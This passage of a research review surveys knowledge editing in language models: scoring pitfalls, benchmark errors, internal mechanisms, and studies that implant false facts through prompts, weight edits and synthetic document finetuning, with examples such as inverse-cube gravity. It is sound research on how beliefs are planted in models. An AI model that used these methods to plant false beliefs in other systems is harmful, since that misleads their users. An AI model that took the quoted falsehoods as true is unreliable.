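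Training on documents can also override a denial. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts by synthetic document finetuning and added notices that the documents were false. The notices clearly weakened the implanted belief only for egregious falsehoods, even though the same models easily recognized that the documents were untrustworthy when asked directly. This resembles the negated edits, except that the denial was a separate notice rather than a "not" inside the sentence.

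Synthetic documents may still do better than MEMIT at changing whether a model treats a claim as true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures how strongly a model's internal activity marks a statement as false. In models finetuned on documents about one false fact, the score was 0.006 for that fact and 0.324 for false facts implanted in other models. The change was therefore specific to the implanted fact rather than a general tendency to accept falsehoods.

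## Checks on how the metrics are scored

The near-perfect recall scores in many editing papers depend on a generous way of marking answers called teacher forcing. At each step, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens and checks only the model's top choice for the next one. Suppose an edit makes "Horacio Coppola" the answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" A model that would have begun with "Hans" is still given "Horacio", and gets partial credit if it then chooses "Coppola". In free generation the model continues from its own words, so a wrong start usually makes the whole answer wrong.

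For a target with tokens $o_1^*, \dots, o_m^*$, the teacher-forced score for one edit is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_{x} P'(x \mid p, o_1^*, \dots, o_{j-1}^*) = o_j^*\big]$$

The two procedures give different results because of partial credit. If the tester required every token to be right, they would agree up to the length of the target, because a model that chooses each token correctly when given the correct preceding tokens will also write the whole target unaided. They also agree when the target is a single token.

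*Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) reviews the developers' own evaluations of 12 editing methods. Eleven of the 12 used teacher forcing, and ten left out portability.

### The same edits under stricter marking

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much the way edits are scored affects the results. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. They then scored the same edits in two ways. The usual way gives the model only the question, applies teacher forcing, cuts the answer at the target's length and counts matching tokens. The stricter way adds task instructions, lets the model write until it stops, and uses a second language model to judge whether the answer is correct.

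With one edit at a time, average recall on QAEdit fell from 95.6% to 38.9% across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The abstract's 38.5% is for Llama 2 alone. The older datasets showed similar falls, to 43.8% on zsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact, so QAEdit's harder questions can't be the main cause. Without GRACE and WISE, two methods that store edits in added components, the fall on QAEdit is much smaller, from 94% to 56%.

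Yang and colleagues also changed the scoring one step at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

| Marking, each row adding one change | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual marking | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Task instructions before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| Free generation | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
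| A model judges the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

For every method except GRACE, the largest drop in score came from letting the model end its own answer, although the abstract singles out teacher forcing. Some of the resulting errors have little to do with whether the model holds the fact. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics and then repeated his name many times. Another contradicted itself, writing that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The scores don't separate these two kinds of error, so ROME's true recall on these questions is probably between 56% and 78%.

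Adding instructions to the prompt lowered recall for all five editing methods, although instructions usually help the unedited Llama 3. GRACE lost more than half of its successes from this change alone, before the scoring method changed. Evidently some edits work only when the prompt nearly matches the text used to make the edit.

### When the marking changes the ranking

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) show in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* that stricter marking lowers some methods' scores more than others. They made edits in batches of 16 and scored each dataset in every way its records allowed. The table gives GPT-J's overall accuracy, which combines questions about the edit with questions whose answers should stay the same. The "Retrieval" method puts the four stored edits most similar to the question into the prompt.

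| Dataset and marking | No edit | MEMIT | LoRA | In-context | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, comparison of two answers | 61.4 | 86.6 | 68.8 | 79.4 | 80.0 |
| CounterFact, teacher forcing | 9.5 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 39.1 | 36.5 |
| CounterFact, target appears in generated text | 20.0 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 51.1 | 50.5 |
| RippleEdits, teacher forcing | 35.3 | 50.2 | 59.1 | 62.6 | 62.1 |
| RippleEdits, target appears in generated text | 54.3 | 47.5 | 53.7 | 47.8 | 50.0 |

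On CounterFact, MEMIT ranks first under the comparison its developers used, last under teacher forcing and third on generated text. (Pohl and colleagues write that it came last under both teacher forcing and text generation, but LoRA scored lower on generated text.) On RippleEdits, every method beats the unedited model under teacher forcing, but none does on generated text. The unedited model has an advantage on this benchmark because some questions test retained knowledge, and it passes those by design.

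Searching generated text for the target can give credit for a mention that doesn't answer the prompt. GPT-J continued "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" with a passage about the Italian Parliament, and received credit for "Rome" because the passage later mentioned it as his birthplace. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 cases by hand, most of them chosen because a match appeared late in the text, and found that such false matches became more common beyond about 30 tokens. At 24 tokens, the search agreed with human raters in 88 to 92% of cases. RippleEdits normally allows 20 tokens, so false matches are probably a small problem there. They could still inflate the score of an edit that makes the model mention the target whatever the question.

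### Many edits, and models that reason

Real users would make many edits to one model. Yang and colleagues found that average recall was 9.3% under strict marking after 1,000 successive QAEdit edits. FT-M scored 40.5%, while ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less. The collapse would have been much the same under the usual marking, which put ROME and MEMIT below 12%, but testing one edit at a time had hidden it.

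Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, combined free generation, a model as judge and portability questions. After a long sequence of zsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit still had 69.5% recall but only 8.6% portability. They also edited a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason in writing before answering. These are the results for single edits to that version. SCR leaves the weights unchanged and retrieves the new fact as text.

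| Method | Recall | Paraphrases | Portability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 42.0 | 18.0 | 3.0 |
| MEND | 36.0 | 42.0 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 24.0 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| GRACE | 31.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 15.5 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 15.5 |

Recall is low partly because of self-refutation, which Li, Zhang and colleagues also found. Ren and colleagues describe other cases in which the model invented an explanation for the new fact. Teacher forcing would miss both because it scores only the target.

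Ren and colleagues define specificity as an unchanged answer. By that definition, the unedited model would score 100%, but its score in the specificity column is 15.5%. This suggests that they marked answers against a reference key that the model mostly failed to match even before editing. AlphaEdit's 13.5% is therefore a small drop from the unedited model's score.

### Contradictions in MQuAKE

Errors in the data can also look like failures of the edit. In *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited the multi-hop benchmark MQuAKE. One chain in the benchmark changes the official language of Helsinki to Black Speech, whose creator is J. R. R. Tolkien. Another asks who created the official language of the city where the company Housemarque has its headquarters. That city is Helsinki, but this chain leaves the language as Finnish and changes its creator to William Shakespeare.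 A model that receives both edits should answer "Tolkien" to the second question, but that answer is scored as wrong because the key lists Shakespeare.

The error rate depends on how many chains the tester edits at once. In the 3,000-chain subset that most studies use:

| Chains edited at once | Edited chains with a contradicted answer | Unedited chains with a contradicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
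| 100 | 14 | 2,013 |
| 1,000 | 265 | 1,772 |
| 3,000 | 998 | 0 |

The audit's headline figures are 33% for the 998 chains and 76% for unedited chains after 100 edits in the companion set of real-world changes. The 76% figure rarely affects published results because most studies score only the edited chains. Zhong, Lu and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that studies should score both kinds of chain.

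*MQuAKE* released a corrected subset in September 2024 that removed the contradictions among edited chains. Results for one chain at a time changed little. GPT-J's multi-hop accuracy went from 43.4% to 40.5% before editing, and from 8.1% to 7.0% after MEMIT. Old and new results are still easy to confuse because later work, including *CaKE* (2025), uses both versions.

A different error affects every setting. In 672 of the original 3,000 chains, all three versions of the question leave out a step. One chain concerns the religion of Albert Mohler's employer, but the questions are only about Mohler's own religion. An unedited model may still pass if the two religions are the same. Once an edit changes the employer, a model that correctly answers the question as written will fail. The corrected subset still has 633 such chains.

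Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the scores of good methods most. Zhong, Lu and colleagues tested their own method, GWalk, which stores edits as a graph and looks them up by subject and relation. With all 3,000 chains edited, its accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B rose from 39.6% to 71.5% after they repaired the data. Methods that edit the model's weights still scored low on a subset free of contradictions. ROME scored below 1% with 100 or more chains edited, and MEND scored between 7% and 13%.

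The audit also raises doubts about PokeMQA, a memory method whose developers trained part of it on some of the MQuAKE chains. With two models, PokeMQA correctly answered 27 to 31% of the edited questions from those chains and 3 to 4% of those from other chains. The other chains are somewhat harder. GWalk also did worse on them, but its accuracy fell by much less.

### Which way each choice pushes

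The last column shows how each choice affects the apparent gap between recall of an edit and its consequences.

| Scoring choice | Direction of bias | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, or cutting answers at the target's length | Recall too high | Wider, unless consequences get the same treatment |
| Accepting the target anywhere in a long answer | Too high | Narrower if applied to consequences |
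| Passing a chain if any of three phrasings succeeds | Multi-hop accuracy too high | Narrower |
| Dropping failed edits before scoring | Portability too high for methods that often fail | Narrower for those methods |
| Incomplete answer keys | Portability too low | Wider |
| Contradictory edits or questions with missing steps | Multi-hop accuracy too low | Wider |
| Counting any unchanged answer as a success | Specificity too high for edits that do little | No direct effect |

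The any-of-three rule also distorts comparisons between edited and unedited models. If the three phrasings succeed independently, GPT-J's score of 40.5% before editing corresponds to 15.9% per question, and its score of 7.0% after MEMIT corresponds to 2.4%. Under this assumption, the rule increases the drop from 13.5 to 33.5 percentage points but makes the relative drop look slightly smaller.

Dropping failed edits, as RippleEdits does, suits a test of the recall item but favours methods that succeed only on easy edits. The filter is also only as strict as the recall score. If a failed edit passes because of a stray match, its failed consequences count unfairly against the recall item.

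Correct answers missing from the Wikidata key, such as a person's other professions, get no credit. In a manual check, Pohl and colleagues found few correct answers that the text search had missed, but their raters used the same expected answers, so they would not have noticed gaps in the key.

Specificity measures whether an edit leaves a model's other answers unchanged. A model that wrongly dated a clock tower before an edit passes if it repeats the wrong date afterwards and is marked down if it corrects the date. This is reasonable for detecting side effects, but a method can score well by changing almost nothing. In Yang and colleagues' test, GRACE had perfect specificity after 1,000 edits but about 2% recall.

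### How much of the gap remains

Better scoring narrows the gap between recall and portability, mostly by lowering recall, but doesn't close it. On Llama 3.1, AlphaEdit still scored 69.5% on recall and 8.6% on portability when the model generated answers freely and the same judge scored both.

The faulty questions in MQuAKE can't account for the result with MEMIT either. Even if all of the edited model's correct answers came from the 2,367 chains with complete questions, its accuracy on those chains would be at most 8.9%. The unedited model must have scored at least 24.6% on them, even if it passed every faulty chain. The difference is smaller for ROME with chain-of-thought prompting, where the edited model could have scored as high as 25.2% and the unedited model as low as 23.3%. The data errors could explain that difference, but only if the edited model failed nearly every faulty chain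 and the unedited model passed nearly every one.

In the reasoning model, portability was about half of recall for both ROME (18.0 against 36.0) and the retrieval method SCR (41.9 against 85.0). Much of ROME's gap between portability and recall may therefore come from the difficulty of the questions, as with Yao and colleagues' one-step inferences. AlphaEdit's portability was only a fifth of its recall, and GRACE's was no better than the unedited model's.

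Strict marking also makes correlations more informative, because recall is no longer near 100%. Across all nine methods that Ren and colleagues tried on the reasoning model, recall has a rank correlation of 0.84 with portability and 0.69 with specificity, unlike in Huang and colleagues' results. Paraphrase scores correlate more strongly with portability, at 0.92. These figures are rough because there are only nine methods, several of which barely worked.

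Ren and colleagues don't correlate the metrics with one another. They correlate each one with a measure of how far successive edits distort the model's internal activity. If two metrics have correlations $r_1$ and $r_2$ with the same third quantity, their correlation with each other is at least

$$r_1r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

For ROME, the reported correlations are −0.865 for recall, −0.862 for portability and −0.913 for specificity. Recall must therefore correlate at 0.49 or more with portability, and at 0.58 or more with specificity, even though specificity should be independent of recall. This is probably because all three scores collapse as edits accumulate. These correlations are measured across stages of one model's decline, so they give little evidence of whether the model also gets the consequences right for the individual edits that pass the recall item.

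## Measurements inside the model: gradients and layers

Question-answering scores can show that an edit did not carry over to one of its consequences, but not why. To find out, researchers have compared the gradients and internal representations of different facts and traced two-hop answers through the model's layers.

### Gradient similarity

The gradient of an answer's probability lists, for each weight in the model, how much a small increase in that weight would raise or lower the probability. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, introduced a measure called GradSim, the cosine similarity between the gradients of two facts. If $q_x$ and $a_x$ are the question and original answer for the edited fact, and $q_y$ and $a_y$ are those for a related fact, then

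$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \frac{g_x \cdot g_y}{\lVert g_x\rVert\,\lVert g_y\rVert}, \qquad g_x = \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x), \quad g_y = \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)$$

Suppose a model had only three weights, and the gradient was $(2, 1, 2)$ for "French" as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue and $(1, 2, 2)$ for "Romance" as the language branch French belongs to. Both vectors have length 3 and their dot product is 8, so GradSim is $8/9$, or about 0.89. If the gradient for "actress" as her profession were $(2, -2, -1)$, its dot product with the "French" gradient would be 0, so GradSim would also be 0.

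A small change $\Delta$ to the weights changes the related answer's probability by about $g_y \cdot \Delta$. An edit that moves the weights directly against $g_x$, to make "French" less likely, therefore also makes "Romance" less likely but does not affect "actress". This calculation gives no reason for "Germanic" to replace "Romance". GradSim indicates which old answers an edit will disturb, but it does not take entailment into account.

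Qin and colleagues made ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. They compared GradSim with success on the four RippleEdits criteria that require a new answer. They measured success by sampled answers and by gains in the correct answer's log probability. The correlation was positive for both models and both methods, and was as high as 0.85. That figure may overstate how well GradSim predicts individual consequences. The data points fell into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and failed edits, and a gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within each one. They also acknowledge that they have not shown the relationship to be causal.

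The paper then examines three kinds of failure, one of which is negation. After an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The abstract says that the three kinds of failure often go with very low GradSim, but in the negation results the plain and negated facts have very similar gradients, and their probabilities rise almost together.

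The model makes what Qin and colleagues call an over-ripple error when it answers "Syria" to a question about which language DiCaprio speaks. For that question, "Syria" has a much higher gradient similarity to the edited fact than the correct answer, "Arabic", does. The cross-lingual case fits the abstract better. In the bilingual model Baichuan, similarities between English and Chinese versions of a fact were mostly near zero, and edits rarely transferred. This is consistent with Verma and colleagues' geometric study, in which little of ROME's change reached distant languages.

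### Closeness in latent space

Other studies compare the vectors that represent facts in the model's latent space. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, argue that similarity in this space is the main source of ripple effects, by which they mean unwanted changes. They edited GPT-2 XL and measured how the perplexity of about 30,000 facts changed. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns a text a lower probability. The number of links between two facts in a knowledge graph had no consistent relation to these changes.

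After 200 clustered MEMIT edits, perplexity rose by 1.18 for the facts most similar to the edited ones and by 0.31 for facts two steps away in a similarity graph, and fell by 0.80 for unconnected facts. In the knowledge graph the order was reversed, and perplexity rose most for unconnected facts. This pattern supports Wang and colleagues, but it isn't general. Fifty scattered ROME edits evidently damaged the whole model, raising perplexity by between 980 and 1,002 at every distance in the similarity graph.

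Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, compared GradSim with a simpler measure, the cosine similarity of two facts' internal states at a single layer. They used five editing methods on three models, with 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and a control fact for each model. The simpler measure correlated more strongly with the size of the change in the control fact's output, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim.

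The size of the advantage is uncertain. For Llama 3, the study's layer-by-layer analysis gives correlations of 0.62 to 0.71, but its main results give 0.80 to 0.88. The researchers also chose pairs that covered a wide range of changes, which tends to raise correlations. They measured how much an answer changed, not whether it changed correctly, and they call their analysis correlational. Measuring only the size of the change may explain why their results differ from those of Qin and colleagues, who counted rises and falls separately and found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same. An edit can push similar facts in either direction.

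Facts with high similarity are often not logically related. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts in Baser and colleagues' collection of 11,427, and hardly any of those could follow from her citizenship.

Closeness can even prevent a consequence from following. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* used five editing methods on GPT-J and found that wanted changes were most common when the keys of the edited and related facts were moderately similar. Very similar keys could make them less common if the two facts needed different new answers. Unwanted changes became more common as similarity increased. The paper treats these patterns as correlations too, but a simple limit on what one matrix can do helps to explain them. If an edited matrix $\hat{W}$ returns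 values $v_1$ and $v_2$ for keys $k_1$ and $k_2$, then

$$\lVert v_1 - v_2\rVert = \lVert \hat{W}(k_1 - k_2)\rVert \le \lVert \hat{W}\rVert\,\lVert k_1 - k_2\rVert$$

If two questions about Darrieux produce almost the same key, they will retrieve almost the same value, unless the matrix has very large weights. Later layers then have to turn that value into "English" for one question and "Germanic" for the other.

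If edits spread by similarity, a model could correctly answer "Germanic" only through loose association. The same mechanism would make "English" more likely after "is not". A researcher could test this by comparing entailed and non-entailed questions with matched GradSim scores. If the entailed answers still updated more often, similarity alone couldn't explain the difference.

### How a model answers a two-hop question

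Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied unedited Llama and Pythia models on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify John Lennon, the intermediate entity, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. To see what an internal state represented, the researchers copied it into a separate prompt that led the model to describe it. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, they found the following sequence when the model answered correctly:

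1. By about layer 9, on average, the state at the word "Imagine" represents Lennon.
2. Around layer 10, information from that word starts to reach the end of the prompt.
3. By about layer 14, the state at the end of the prompt represents Ono.

These averages cover only the cases where the method detected something, which was 46% of cases for Lennon's step and 74% for Ono's. When the model got a question wrong despite being able to recall both facts, the intermediate entity appeared about three layers later, although information had already begun to move on at around layer 7. Not every model showed this delay. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports the same order of steps in a model trained for two-hop reasoning, with the second step starting after layer 5.

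Biran and colleagues also changed the model's states rather than only reading them. They took a state from a later layer and put it back into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to finish the computation. This "back-patching" corrected 32 to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position in the prompt. The result suggests that many failures occur because the model runs out of suitable layers. However, the researchers counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, so some corrections may be due to chance.

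A model can also retrieve the same fact differently depending on the fact's place in the question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied this in GPT-J in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*. When a prompt names Spain and asks for its capital, the model retrieves the answer at the word "Spain", in shallow feed-forward layers. When the prompt asks for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship, the representation of Spain emerges at the end of the prompt and peaks at layers 15 to 17, and that of the answer peaks at layers 21 to 24.

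Zhang and colleagues then weakened the intermediate entity's signal at the end of the prompt. At layers 17 to 19, this lowered the final answer's probability, while weakening an unrelated word had no significant effect. This is causal evidence that the model uses the intermediate entity. Their evidence that deeper feed-forward layers do the retrieving is weaker, because they changed the output of a feed-forward block and read the answer's probability from that same output, without following the change through to the model's final answer.

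### ROME at different depths

Because of this order, a late single-layer edit to the first-hop fact supplies the intermediate entity after the layers that use it. An early edit to the second-hop fact is likely to go unused because the model hasn't yet identified which entity the question is about. He et al. tested this in their January 2026 study of ROME by moving the edit to different layers of GPT-J. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

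| Edited layer | First-hop edit: edited fact recalled | First-hop edit: two-hop question | Second-hop edit: edited fact recalled | Second-hop edit: two-hop question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

The model also recalls late edits less often, which hides part of the pattern. Two-hop accuracy divided by recall falls from 31% at layer 5 to 10% at layer 20 for first-hop edits, but rises from 5% to 36% for second-hop edits. The target of a second-hop edit is also the correct final answer, so a general bias towards the target could contribute to the rise. This bias probably isn't the whole explanation, because recall of the other, unedited fact was slightly higher after edits at layer 20 than at layer 5.

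Hopping too late is the first of three failure modes that He and colleagues identify. The second is that edits at later layers depend more on exact wording. The average cosine similarity between the keys for an original question and its paraphrase fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. The evidence linking this lower similarity to the dependence on wording is correlational, but the way ROME uses keys makes a causal link plausible.

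The third is overfitting to the edited fact, where the model stops at the intermediate answer, such as "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France". After first-hop edits at layer 5, ruling out the intermediate answer raised the number of correct answers from 85 to 121. For unedited GPT-J, it raised the number only from 121 to 125.

He and colleagues wrote facts into six layers because the same fact can be either the first or the second hop of a question. This raised average two-hop accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6%, with all of the gain coming from second-hop edits. It also sharply reduced specificity and made the model's text much more repetitive. Changing the layer of an edit is a causal intervention, but the gain may still reflect a tendency to repeat the edit's target.

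### Replacing what the second hop reads

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, avoided this ambiguity with 213 questions that use the edited fact only as a step towards a different answer. One edit makes the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, and the question asks for the official language of her country. Qwen2.5 7B answered "Latvia" after ordinary fine-tuning and "Russian" after training with CaKE. Overall, the fine-tuned model got 30% of the questions right, while the unedited model got 54% of the original versions right.

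Shi looked at the internal state at the end of the phrase that describes the intermediate entity. By layer 24 of 28, where the second hop finishes using this state, it was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions after fine-tuning, compared with 23% before. Shi then replaced it with the unedited model's state from reading the new entity's name in a neutral sentence. On sentence-completion prompts, this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to 54–55%. The unedited model scored 51% with its own facts. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

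This is the strongest causal evidence here about why fine-tuned models fail questions about the consequences of a new fact. The model can still perform the second step, but the new entity usually doesn't reach that step in a usable form. Training the model to produce the right internal state, without any multi-hop examples, raised accuracy on the 213 questions to 71%.

The way an edit enters the weights can make a fact easy to output without making it available for later steps. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) found that middle and late attention layers do most to promote the new answer after a successful edit. That finding is observational, but they also steered those layers directly. On GPT-2 XL, steering scored 45% on RippleEdits' second kind of compositionality, compared with 0% for ROME, but only 28% on the first kind, compared with 22% for ROME. On Llama 2,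 steering scored 7% on the first kind, compared with 20% for ROME. The answer to the second kind is usually the edit target, so steering may mostly have made the target easier to output.

### One fact, several routes

AlphaEdit writes a fact into early layers, keyed to the subject's name, and the edit works much less well when the question doesn't name that subject. In Shi's tests on Qwen2.5, AlphaEdit's two-hop accuracy was 58% when only the first hop had changed, so that the question named the edited subject. It was 9% when only the second hop had changed and the model had to infer the subject. Across three models, accuracy never exceeded 12% when the edit changed the second hop or both hops.

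The recall item for Darrieux names her, so it tests the route that these methods change. A high score doesn't show what the model will output when it must first identify her from a description. It also doesn't show that the old fact is gone, since the later layers may still supply "French". Elhelo and colleagues' finding that different question formats rely on different components is consistent with this, although it concerns formats rather than hops.

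This complicates the idea that a belief is a single state on which other answers depend. Each layer has its own weights, so if a model can retrieve an ordinary fact at several depths, it probably stores that fact more than once. An unedited model could still have a belief in the thin sense if those copies agree and its answers depend on them. An edit that changes only one copy leaves the model with conflicting answers, and the recall item tests only one of them. But most of the evidence for separate routes comes from GPT-J and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Biran and colleagues also expect that other routes exist.

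A researcher could test a second route to the edited fact by asking for the mother tongue of the star of *The Earrings of Madame de…*, in which Darrieux played the lead. The unedited model would first have to identify her as the star and answer "French". After the edit, an answer of "English" would be evidence that the edit affects answers to questions that don't name her, provided that the model still answers "French" for the stars of other French films.

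## The same fact implanted by prompt, weight edit and synthetic documents

When an edit changes the answer to the recall item and nothing else, there are two possible explanations. The recall item may not measure a belief, even for facts the model learned in pre-training. Or it may normally measure one, but the edit changed the answer without changing the belief that usually produces it, much as holding a match under a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room. In that case, the item could still measure beliefs about facts that haven't been edited.

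Most failures described so far fit both explanations. ROME and similar methods adjust a few weights until the recall answer changes, so they could easily act on the reading alone. *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, a theoretical paper, adds that the usual small, local updates do not guarantee that a change will spread to a fact's negation, its reversal or multi-step conclusions drawn from it.

Implanting the same fact in the same model by several methods helps show whether a failure to change the fact's consequences comes from the model or the method. If one method changes both the recall answer and the answers that follow from it, the model can evidently learn a new fact and apply it elsewhere. If another method changes only the recall answer, the method is probably the cause.

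### Twenty-four false facts

In *Believe It or Not* (October 2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues implanted the same false facts by prompt, weight edit and synthetic documents, mostly in the chat model Llama 3.3 70B. They wanted to measure belief depth, meaning how far an implanted fact generalizes, withstands challenge and resembles genuine knowledge inside the model. The 24 facts fall into four classes.

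| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious (contradicts basic knowledge) | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle (technical, and plausible at first sight) | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariffs without ever imposing them |

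The events after the cutoff are the easiest test, because Llama had nothing to unlearn and often favoured the false version already. (The appendix describes one of them, the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers, as it really happened, presumably by mistake.)

For each fact, the researchers used a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. In one such world, professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes, instead of the usual 350°F, and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. A long description can settle questions that a bare edit leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would stay the same length under inverse-cube gravity, so Hase and colleagues' objection to underspecified edits has less force here.

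The team then implanted each description in three ways. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation), and the team kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they broke the description into single-sentence claims and applied AlphaEdit to each, so that the model would complete "The optimal temperature for cake baking is" with "450F". For synthetic document finetuning, a language model wrote 40,000 documents per fact, including textbook passages, news articles and academic papers. The team then used LoRA to train Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts. The web texts, along with a tag at the start of each synthetic document, made the model less likely to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations.

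The synthetic documents for one fact total about 20 million tokens. AlphaEdit used a list of short sentences, and adding more rewordings of each claim did not consistently improve its results.

### Putting the fact to use

Three tests measure whether the model uses the implanted fact. In downstream tasks, the model does something for which the fact matters, such as writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a cake recipe. In causal implication questions, it answers a question about a consequence of the fact, which the question doesn't mention, such as which safety rules about temperature a commercial bakery should have. In Fermi estimates, it makes a rough calculation whose result would differ if the fact were true, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, since an oven's working temperature affects how long it lasts. Claude then judged whether each answer fitted the false version or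 the true one better.

Models given the fact by prompt or synthetic documents usually used it on all three tests, although less often for egregious facts in the downstream tasks. After training on inverse-cube gravity, the model changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets. AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect or consequence of the story without the rest. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly found that when the recorded opinions of public figures were edited, the edited opinion often conflicted with the evidence the model generated to support it.

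The implanted facts also carried over to other languages. Slocum and colleagues wrote all the documents in English, then asked open questions about the facts in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The model's answers fitted the false fact as often as they did in English. Edits made in English with ROME and MEMIT rarely carried over to Chinese, and this result suggests that those failures were largely due to the edits. But it doesn't show that a fact mentioned once in English will carry over. The model was trained on thousands of documents about each fact, and little of what models learned from ordinary English text carried over to Persian.

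### Challenge and longer reasoning

To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the model to find the errors in a text that supported the implanted fact and had Claude argue against the fact for four turns.

The prompted models often abandoned the implanted fact. The warning about finetuning only slightly reduced belief in facts from synthetic documents, and that belief also persisted through most of the debates. Asked about the Kansas vote after the warning, the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model answered correctly that the amendment had failed. The model trained on synthetic documents repeated that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48% and had triggered a six-week abortion ban.

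Egregiously false facts were more fragile. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text. This resembles the simulator hypothesis, in which the model keeps the old fact and can express it when simulating other speakers. But the model was also told that the text came from another model with false beliefs. That hint makes an inverse-cube law an obvious candidate for the false belief, so the model need not have disbelieved the law while solving the problems.

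Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3 32B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, and encouraged or forced it to think for up to about 1,200 tokens. None of the four methods they tried consistently reduced its belief in them, and the model switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning at most 10% of the time. In one case it noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes and still chose 450°F. The researchers suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they believe.

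Resistance to argument isn't always a sign of a better belief, since a reasonable agent who learns that someone has tampered with her memory should become less confident. Judging how much resistance to expect also requires a comparison with ordinary facts, which one of the appendix experiments provides. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the finetuned models often abandoned the false fact. When the search returned the false account to the unedited model, it abandoned the truth about as often for most classes of fact, so in this respect implanted facts behaved like facts from pre-training.

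Other methods can make a model resist challenges to a new fact without much sign that it believes the fact. Cao and colleagues tested 120 CounterFact edits with two kinds of prompt that cast doubt on the new fact. The table gives the success rates for Llama 2 7B. SAKE and MEGA are steering methods, which alter the model's internal activity when a detector classifies a question as within the edit's scope.

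| Method | Recall item | First doubt prompt | Second doubt prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE (in-context) | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| ROME | 100 | 3 | 41 |
| MEMIT | 100 | 12 | 54 |
| SAKE | 98 | 92 | 96 |
| MEGA | 99 | 100 | 97 |

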